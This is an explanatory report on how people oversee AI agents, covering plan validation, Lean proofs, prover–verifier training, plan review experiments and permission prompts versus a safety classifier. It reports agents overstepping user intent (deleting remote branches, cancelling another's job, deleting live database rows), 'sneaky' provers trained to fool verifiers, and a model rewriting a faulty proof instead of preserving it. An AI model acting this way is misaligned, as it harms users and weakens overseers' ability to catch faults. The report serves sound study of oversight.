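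| After this step | Old copy | New copy | Users | Does a copy known to be good exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Known to be good | None | Old server | Yes |
| 1. Copy the data | Known to be good | Unverified | Old server | Yes |
| 2. Switch users over | Known to be good | Unverified | New server | Yes |
| 3. Delete the old copy | Gone | Unverified | New server | **No** |

The procedure rejects the plan at step 3. The users have moved, so the precondition for deleting is met, but deleting would leave the company without a copy known to be good.

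The result depends on the description. If the description omitted the company's rule, the procedure would stop one step later, because verification needs an old copy that no longer exists. If it also defined verification as only opening the new database and running a query, all four steps would pass, the goal would be met at the end, and the procedure would accept the plan.

Validating a plan takes less work than finding one. Four steps can go in 24 different orders, and only two of them satisfy the full description: copying must come first and deletion last, with verification and the switch in either order between them. Someone trying the orders one by one might need 23 attempts to find a valid one, while checking a proposed order takes a single pass. With ten steps there are more than 3.6 million orders, but the check still takes a single pass. Planning programs search more efficiently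 than this, but they can still take far longer than a validator.

The best-known validator is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004. The International Planning Competition has used it to check the plans that competing programs produce. VAL reads the plan, along with descriptions of the possible actions, the initial facts and the goal written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the field's standard notation. If a precondition fails, VAL reports the step and which fact would have to be different. It also handles changing quantities, such as fuel, and actions that take time, both of which need more than the simple loop above.

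A validator's verdict doesn't depend on who or what wrote the plan, which makes it useful for checking plans from language models. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues) mentions earlier work in which a language model proposes a plan, a validator reports the errors, and the model uses the report to try again.

### When the model of the world is wrong

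VAL checks a plan only against the description it receives. The corrected database plan, with verification before deletion, would pass. The description doesn't include the nightly import, so the simulation doesn't show the loss of the forty orders.

A planner's description of the world has to leave things out, because one with every detail would be too large to write or to plan with. Daneshi and colleagues show how this can cause problems in a travel booking demonstration, where a conventional planner decides the sequence of bookings and agents based on a language model make them. The planner's description covers matters such as the destination and the means of transport, but it lacks the prices, flight times and hotel check-in times that the booking agents see. An agent can therefore book exactly what it set out to book and still contradict the plan or make the schedule impossible. The researchers'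 remedy is to examine the situation after every booking, correct the description and plan again. This suits actions that can be reversed, such as a hotel reservation that someone can cancel, but it would come too late if an agent had deleted a database.

A plan in ordinary language has no formal description, so someone has to write one, and the plan's wording may not settle what the description should contain. "Verify the new copy" could mean counting the records or comparing every one of them. Researchers have used language models to draft PDDL descriptions, but a person then has to check the draft. Writing and checking a description can still save effort if many plans use it, as when a company moves fifty databases by the same rules.

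### What helps when no validator is available

Even without a formal description, an agent can present its work so that the supervisor has less to reconstruct. One way is to state a specification, which is a description of what must be true of the result, however the agent produces it. For example, a supervisor can test whether every record in the old customer database appears unchanged in the new one, whereas the instruction "move the customer database" leaves them to judge whether the steps look sensible. It helps if the supervisor settles the specification before the agent starts, because an agent that writes it afterwards may just describe what it did.

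When a plan states its assumptions, the supervisor doesn't have to think of them. If the plan had included the line "nothing writes to the old database during the move", the administrator could have checked the list of scheduled jobs instead of answering from memory. For this reason, some interfaces for reviewing agents' work show requirements and assumptions. But a list can't include an assumption that nobody thought of, and a long list may seem complete when it isn't.

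Dividing the work into steps that the supervisor can judge separately makes errors easier to locate. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A planning program assigns each operation to a separate agent. The agent doing the first subtraction gets 5 instead of 13, and the later agents then fail as well. A supervisor who saw the input and output of each step could find the cause by checking 16 − 3, whereas the final result would show only that the run had failed.

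In their system, people first define each agent's role and the form of its input and output. A classifier trained on human judgements then flags steps that have probably failed, so that a person can concentrate on those. The researchers removed invalid plans before testing the system, so they tested how steps were executed but not whether they were the right steps. This seriously limits its use for someone supervising the database migration, where the steps were in the wrong order. To judge steps separately without missing such faults, the supervisor needs to know what each step requires and what state it leaves behind, which is the information a validator uses.

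Observable intermediate results let the supervisor compare the plan with what is happening. If the agent reports the number of records in each table after copying, a skipped table shows up before anyone deletes anything. Evidence is more useful when the agent links it to a particular claim. "All 212 tables match" is easy to confirm if it links to the comparison's output, and tedious if that output is somewhere in a 4,000-line log. The supervisor also has to ask whether the evidence supports the claim, since matching record counts would not reveal that every telephone number had lost its last digit.

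Reversible actions let the supervisor wait for better evidence, although they do not make an error easier to see in advance. If the agent takes the old database offline for a month instead of deleting it, the company can learn from actual use whether the new one works.

A version of the database plan with these features might look like this:

| Step | Assumption to confirm | Evidence for the supervisor | How to undo the step |
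|---|---|---|---|
| Make the old database read-only | The company can manage without changes during the move | Attempts to write fail and appear in the log | Allow writing again |
| Copy the data | The copying tool supports every type of data | Record counts for each table | Delete the new copy |
| Verify the new copy | The comparison covers every table | A report of all differences | Nothing to undo |
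| Switch users over | All programs work with the new server | Test logins and queries | Switch back and carry over any new records |
| Keep the old copy offline for a month, then delete it | Nobody needs it any longer | No requests for it | Impossible after deletion |

The first step deals with the nightly import even if nobody remembers it. The job fails to write its forty orders and logs an error, and the staff can rerun it on the new server. But the new plan is longer, and a supervisor with twenty such tables to read in an afternoon may start to skim.

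### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has a stricter form of step-by-step checking. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a person or an AI system states a theorem and writes its proof as code. A small program at Lean's core checks that each inference follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and Lean rejects the proof if any inference doesn't. A reader doesn't have to trust the proof's author, and the program checks a 1,000-page proof as thoroughly as a one-page proof.

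Someone writing a proof in Lean can use the keyword "sorry" to make Lean accept a step without proof, or can add an axiom that assumes what needed proving. A reviewer can search for both. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs for ten mathematical results OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no "sorry".

Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a copying tool loses no data, but writes a theorem that every record in the new database is also in the old one. A tool that copies nothing satisfies this theorem, because an empty database contains no record that is missing from the old one. The proof would be valid, and a person would have to notice that the theorem should be that every record in the old database is also in the new one. Reading one statement is usually much less work than checking the whole proof,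 but it requires someone who understands both Lean and the subject.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly the unedited work of an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that experts typically need months or years to review a major result.

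Lean could have saved the experts much of this work, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release and revised 14 more. It withdrew the three because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Lean catches wrong signs that a tired reader misses, but only if somebody has put the argument into Lean.

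The same article quotes Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, who thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Lean could not have done that sorting for him, because it checks only whether a theorem follows. A correct proof can also be unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

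Even a result with a Lean proof may come with a written proof that nobody has checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the school-level theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression gives 1 and the factorised one gives −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

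Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how success is judged. An AI system that revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it has reason to repair or replace a faulty argument rather than preserve it. They found similar differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem and the accompanying Lean code. The paper bounds one quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere, both a bound and the method of proof differ.

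The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who have checked the formal statement can therefore rely on the Lean code to establish that the theorem is true, but not to justify using the four-derivative bound in other work, because the code does not verify that bound. To find such differences, people have to read both versions, which Bastounis and colleagues call "highly time consuming". They also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, but that claim concerns all possible texts, so it does not rule out a reliable translation of a particular paper.

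On 26 October OpenAI also said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can check the result only by proving it themselves.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

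Most of an agent's work is too informal to check in Lean. Researchers have therefore tried to train language models to write ordinary-language solutions that a less capable reader can check. One method is the prover–verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to school mathematics problems in 2024. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, judges them, standing in for a person who is less capable than the AI system.

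The researchers set two requirements. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness, which here describes the verifier and not a plan, means that it rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. Real models can only approximate both. Training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
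2. They train the prover against this verifier. For each problem, an instruction tells the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, reset both models and begin again.

The reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, with the solution itself included in the average:

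- If *V*′ is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), the reward is *V*′.
- If *V*′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −*V*′.
- If *V*′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

An unconvincing solution is therefore penalised even if it is correct. The researchers also tried putting correctness first, but the verifier then did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. The relative size of the models, measured by the computing power used to train them, also mattered. Training worked when the verifier was about a thousandth the size of the prover, but became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more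 robust.

To test whether people benefited, the researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. They had also trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions stayed correct but grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, people made nearly twice as many errors on such highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Over the rounds of the prover–verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these were about as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and the prover solved far more problems.

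The prover trained to be legible solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct, a difference that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Their human test excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and problems on which the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. A company can't leave out its weakest supervisors or its hardest tasks in this way. In a pilot study with only ten contractors, they seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

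The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since it used models from the GPT-4 family and problems that current systems solve easily. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model find the answer and another write the explanation. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, training a solver only for correctness and then a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a prover they trained with a method similar to the original scored 22.3%.

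The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the older-style prover wrote its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain part of its low score. Their models were also small and old. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people judged them more accurately. Their training requires the translator to keep the solver's answer but not its reasoning, so a clear translation may still be a poor account of how the solver reached the answer.

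## Reviewing a plan before it runs

Coding agents now produce more code than people can read line by line. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. The plan for that much code may fit on a page, and the supervisor can read it before the agent spends time or money writing the code. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) always reviews the plan after making a vague request, because the agent may otherwise do a lot of work in the wrong direction. Another finds code much easier to review after telling the agent exactly how to build it. These accounts explain why developers like plans, but they do not show how many faults people find by reading them.

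### What a plan can and cannot reveal

A supervisor can find a fault in a plan only if the plan contains some evidence of it, as it usually does when steps are missing or in the wrong order. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans that five language models wrote for 71 robot instructions. The models left out an average of 10 or 11 necessary actions per plan, including safety checks and preparation, and put steps in the wrong order. These models were far smaller than those behind current agents, so the count is weak evidence about agents in use today.

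Misread goals are often easier to spot, because the supervisor knows what they wanted. If someone asks an agent to move a company's customer database and the plan copies only active customers, they can see the mistake at once. Supervisors may also have information that the agent lacks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent plans to buy a Surface laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it.

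It is harder to notice something that is absent, and a checklist can help. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a plan is ready for approval when it identifies:

- the intended outcome and what the work excludes
- the inputs and the files that count as authoritative
- every file or system that will change
- the steps in order
- decisions that people still have to make
- a test or other evidence for each important result
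- effects outside the project
- a way to undo the work or recover from failure

The original database plan would have failed on the last item, because the company could not go back to the old copy once the agent had deleted it.

Other problems appear only during the run, so a supervisor can't see them in the plan. Mozannar and colleagues mention a product that is no longer available when the agent tries to buy it. An agent may also change an approved plan when something unexpected happens. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can call its planning component again if, for example, a failing test reveals a deeper problem. The supervisor's approval then means little unless they also see the revised plan.

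### An experiment with six everyday tasks

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people improve an agent's work by editing its plan, supervising its actions, or both. They recruited 347 people online and, after exclusions such as failed attention checks, analysed the results of 248. In a simulation, each participant handled six tasks in random order with an agent that used GPT-3.5-turbo. Nine people in a pilot study had rated the risk of relying on the agent for each candidate task, and the researchers chose three from the riskier half and three from the less risky half.

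They rated plans from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the plan covered every requirement with all necessary details. A plan with missing or wrong details got a 4, and one with a step that would lead to the wrong action got a 3. A 2 meant that the plan covered the requirements but broke the format the agent needed, and a 1 meant that it did not cover them. All three high-risk tasks came with a flawed plan:

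- **Currency exchange (rated 2).** The user wants to buy euros and also sell dollars. The plan puts both under one main step, but the agent takes only one action per main step, so it never makes the sale.
- **Credit card payment (rated 3).** The user gives only the last five digits of the card, and the plan has no step for looking up the full number.
- **Television repair (rated 3).** The last step, notifying the user, matches none of the agent's available actions. In the researchers' sample run, the agent submits the repair request a second time instead.

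The low-risk tasks were setting alarms, booking return flights between London and Amsterdam, and planning a trip to Japan. Their plans all rated 5.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups had to take each plan as written, and two could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. In each pair, one group let the agent carry out the plan alone, while the other approved or corrected its actions one by one. In the table, the number before each slash is for the group that let the agent act alone, and the number after it is for the group that supervised its actions.

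| Task | Quality of the plan as written | Quality when participants could edit | Correct results, plan as written | Correct results, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% / 0% | 10% / 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% / 72% | 66% / 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% / 42% | 36% / 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% / 89% | 75% / 82% |
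| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% / 91% | 92% / 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% / 23% | 3% / 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 54% / 53% | 47% / 56% |

Editing improved only the currency plan, and even there at most 13% of participants ended up with both transactions. It made the repair plan and all three good plans significantly worse. In the final results, editing significantly raised success on the currency task and lowered it on the alarm task, but the other differences could be due to chance.

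A good plan's score falls below 5 if it loses one detail that the agent needs. Participants used the delete button 394 times, added a step 183 times and split one 126 times, so deletions may explain some of the damage. The figures may understate the damage, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

Whether editing helps depends on how often the agent's plans are flawed. Among participants who supervised the actions, editing raised success by an average of about nine percentage points on the three flawed plans and lowered it by three on the good ones. At those rates, editing helps overall only if more than about a quarter of plans are flawed. Among participants who left the actions to the agent, editing lowered average success for both kinds of plan. These averages are rough, but they suggest that as agents get better at planning,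 supervisors who edit freely are less likely to improve a plan and more likely to make it worse.

The trip to Japan shows the limit of reviewing plans. Its plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Nobody could have caught this in the plan, because the agent had not yet searched for itineraries. Supervising the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6% to only 23%. Across the experiment, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended with a wrong result, nearly always because the agent used a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Plans rated 1 or 2 did much worse, leading to a correct result only 1.8% of the time.

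### Trust in the flawed plans

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Participants in the two groups that could not edit the plans all judged the same ones, so their answers can be treated as a detection test. Based on the figures for each task, they expressed distrust in about 13% of their answers on flawed plans and about 13% of those on good plans. That gives a d′ of roughly 0, meaning that their distrust did not separate flawed plans from good ones, and a c of about 1.1, which indicates a strong lean towards acceptance. The programmers who judged assertions had a d′ of 0.62. Across all four groups in He and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.06.

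The question was about the outcome, however, which did not always match the quality of the plan. The flawed credit card plan gave a correct result in 78% of the runs that nobody supervised or edited, so trusting it was reasonable. The trip plan was good but usually led to a bad result. Leaving out both tasks hardly changes the results. Distrust is then about 11% for flawed plans and just under 10% for good ones.

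The faults were also hard to find for an unusual reason. The currency plan clearly includes both transactions, so to find the fault, participants had to remember from the tutorial that the agent takes one action per main step. A supervisor who has used the same agent for months might do better. The stakes were low as well, since participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each high-quality plan or correct result. Because every high-risk task had a flawed plan and every low-risk task had a good one, the experiment cannot show whether people review more carefully when more is at risk.

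Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgement. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan in about half the cases, and on the alarm task it matched less often among people who could edit. They were also less confident in the plans and reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. One participant found the planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

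### Plans people prefer and plans that help

If supervisors approve plans that look fine, it matters whether a plan's appearance predicts its success. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) tested this with 126 people and 300 mathematics and trivia questions, each with two plans. Four language models wrote the plans, and the researchers checked their quality by hand.

Participants first saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly. They then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step, using a calculator or web search. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to answer a question. To work out which plan helped more, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each item is while allowing for the skill of the people who attempted it. Each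 item was a question paired with one plan, so a plan counted as more helpful if people of equal skill did better with it than with the other plan.

The majority preferred the more helpful plan in 52.0% of the mathematics pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs. With this number of questions, neither result is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. Personal taste does not explain the gap between preference and helpfulness, since people did about equally well whether or not they received the plan they had chosen.

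A supervisor usually approves a plan for an agent to follow, so the researchers also gave the same plans to an agent based on GPT-4o. People preferred the plan that helped the agent in 55.3% of the mathematics pairs and 49.0% of the trivia pairs.

People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia, they also liked plans that repeated words from the question, and in mathematics, plans with a repetitive vocabulary, which may look well structured. Together with a measure of readability, these features explained only 12% to 14% of the variation in preference and almost none of the variation in helpfulness, although shorter plans helped somewhat in trivia.

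People can also prefer a familiar method that is harder to follow correctly. One question asked how many three-point shots a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each game. Most people preferred a plan that calculates totals for all the games and divides at the end. The other plan divides first to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 14 and divides the remaining nine by three. Both plans give the right answer, three, but 30% of the people who followed the first plan got it on their first try, while everyone who followed the second did. Each plan in the study had only about seven users on average, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

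In another pair of plans, people preferred the one that used a single web search to find the answer, but that search led one person to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it succeeded. People could not have spotted the problem from the first plan's wording. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most errors came from carrying out correct steps badly.

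Most of the plans were sound, so participants were usually choosing between two workable ones. The experiment therefore does not show that people cannot recognise a wrong plan. As a check on attention, the researchers also included comparisons in which one plan was clearly incorrect, and they excluded only seven people for failing this or a similar check. The results mainly count against approving plans on impression. A plan that is short, neat and close to the wording of the request may be easy to approve, but those qualities are weak evidence that it will work. A supervisor could instead pick one requirement and look for the step that meets it, such as the action that sells the dollars in the currency task.

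### Editing a plan together with the agent

In co-planning, the supervisor and the agent work out the plan together before the agent acts. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then displays the plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. The agent starts only when the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language because people can read it easily, although a plan written as a Python program would allow more complex instructions.

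They hypothesized that co-planning would clear up ambiguity, draw on what the user knows, use people's planning skills where these are better than the agent's, and let the user monitor the run less closely. Monitoring less closely is risky, since about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan went wrong in He and colleagues' results.

Cocoa puts a similar agent inside a document editor. The user highlights a question in the document, the agent proposes a plan, and the two carry it out together. *Cocoa* (2024) points out that editing a plan by hand takes effort and may leave it incoherent. For example, a supervisor might decide to keep the old database for a month but overlook a later step that reuses its disk. A validator like those in the previous section could recheck the plan after every edit. People who tried such a combination in *VeriPlan* (2025) rated it more useful and satisfying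 than a version without verification, though the ratings do not measure whether they found more faults.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) measured what people do with an AI agent's plan. They had 24 spreadsheet users complete one task with a planning mode and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. In the planning mode, the agent asked questions, wrote a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, and waited for approval.

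Only 10 of the 24 participants made any change to the first plan, and only two edited it directly. Most of the benefit seems to have come earlier, when the agent asked questions. Participants answered 88 of its 99 questions, and 37% of their new requirements came up in those answers, compared with only 7% after they had seen the plan. The planning mode reduced the average number of later corrections from 2.2 to 1.4, but people took longer overall, at 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8. The finished spreadsheets and participants' satisfaction with them were similar with and without the planning mode.

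Participants still preferred the planning mode on most questions about creativity and collaboration, and 14 of them liked being able to edit the plan, even though almost nobody did. Kumar and colleagues see value in this sense of control, but it could be a drawback for oversight if a supervisor feels in control without having checked anything. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added the planning mode to Excel. Their experiment was small, and because it included no planted errors, it cannot show whether planning helps people detect faults.

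### Is the plan the best point for review?

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's data. This suggests they pay more attention to plans, but it does not show they judge plans better. If 10 of 100 plans are unsound, someone who rejects 39 at random would catch about four of the unsound ones, while a more skilled supervisor might catch eight by rejecting only 13.

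People also reject plans for reasons other than faults. The agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* lets users only approve a plan or have it revised, so a user who has thought of an extra feature makes the same choice as one who has found an error. In the spreadsheet experiment, 42% of participants changed the first plan, and the tasks were largely matters of taste. A rejection rate near 39% could therefore come mostly from changing preferences.

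Reviewing the plan is clearly worthwhile when a fault would ruin everything that follows, as in the currency task. It may also be the last chance to prevent irreversible damage if the agent will run without further approval. However, He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning. Their evidence is weak, because supervising the actions significantly improved the results only for the trip to Japan.

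Direct evidence from programming is scarce. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examines plan files that developers saved in open-source projects and names their effect on outcomes as the most pressing open question. It proposes comparing code changes with and without a plan file in one large project by how quickly the team accepts them and how often it later reverses them. Even that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of human review, because a plan can help an agent when nobody reviews it.

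To find out when review works best, researchers could seed the same faults into a set of tasks and randomly assign supervisors to review the plan, the individual actions or the finished run. They could then compare how well supervisors distinguished faulty work from sound work (d′) and how long they spent at each stage. The tasks given to plan reviewers would need to include some faults that arise during the run, since otherwise the test would favour plan review.

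## Approving single actions while the agent works

With a permission prompt, the supervisor judges a single action just before the agent would take it. The agent waits for the answer, so the supervisor has time to investigate, but few people seem to use it. They approve nearly every prompt, and the prompt often lacks the information they would need to judge the action well.

### What the prompt shows

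When the model requests a tool, the program that runs the agent checks the request against the current permission mode and any rules the user has saved. If these neither allow nor block the request, the program shows it to the user and waits for a decision. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program does this for edits, commands and most actions that reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

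For the database migration, the prompt might contain only `dropdb customers`, a command that deletes the database called "customers". It does not show whether the agent has verified the new copy. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends asking five questions before approving a command:

- Which files, account or machine does it affect?
- Does it name its target exactly, or use a wildcard that could match other things?
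- Can someone reverse it?
- Could its output reveal a password or another credential?
- Could the agent get the same information first without changing anything?

From the command above, the supervisor can answer the second question but only half of the first, because the old and new servers may both have a database called "customers". The deletion is reversible only if another good copy exists, and the supervisor has to find that out elsewhere.

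The supervisor also has to judge whether the command is what they asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both commands fitted some reading of the request, so a supervisor who checked only for relevance would have approved them.

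*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that gives its approver much of the missing information: the user's task, the history of the run, the command and a report of the command's effects. The approver also looks for delayed effects, such as when a command sets something else to run the next time someone builds the project. But this approver is a language model, and a person who had to read that much for every command might soon stop reading.

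Developers rely on rougher signs to decide how closely to check a request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. About three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Surprise is a poor guide in the database example, because the supervisor expects the deletion, having seen it in the plan.

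A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. Reading every prompt also uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### Anthropic's experiment

Surveys rely on people's own reports of what they do. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic instead hid one clearly dangerous command among the prompts shown to each of 1,053 testers and recorded what they did. It also ran the same commands through the classifier that reviews actions in Auto mode.

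| | Testers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the dangerous command | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Let it through | 910 (86.4%) | 116 (11%) |

The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, while the classifier stopped 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

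The experiment does not establish that habit caused the decline, though habit is a plausible explanation. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the command was random. If it was not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

The 13.6% may be too low an estimate for real work, because some testers may have approved a command that they would have refused on their own machine. It may also be too high, because the command was clearly dangerous and many faults are harder to see. The experiment included no action like the database deletion, which is harmful only because it comes too early. Without a false-alarm rate, it is also unknown how well the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

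The classifier's 89% also comes from obvious cases. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which agents went beyond what its employees wanted. That version missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent. The set was small and contained only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out any that nobody noticed.

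No one appears to have independently replicated the August results. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. He also pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approvals in everyday use

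Anthropic's usage data, like the experiment, show few refusals. In its March post, the company reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have made fewer bad requests. Anthropic may also have counted differently, since it did not explain in either post how it calculated the figures.

People reject plans much more often, 39% of the time, perhaps partly because they seldom have to judge one. A plan usually comes once per task, while prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

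Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed everything that runs through a general programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files as easily as a direct command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The 97% therefore covers only the remaining prompts.

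A saved rule can stay in effect after the reasons for it no longer apply. Someone who allows all Python commands while working on a test project may forget the rule by the time the agent has access to customer records. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may have approved out of fatigue.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

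This was not a randomised comparison, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work or using the agent differently. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. If the safety system flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 classifier sessions, serious harm would have been found in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 classifier sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic also does not say whether a person approved each harmful action in the manual sessions or a saved rule allowed it.

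### An experiment that counted false alarms

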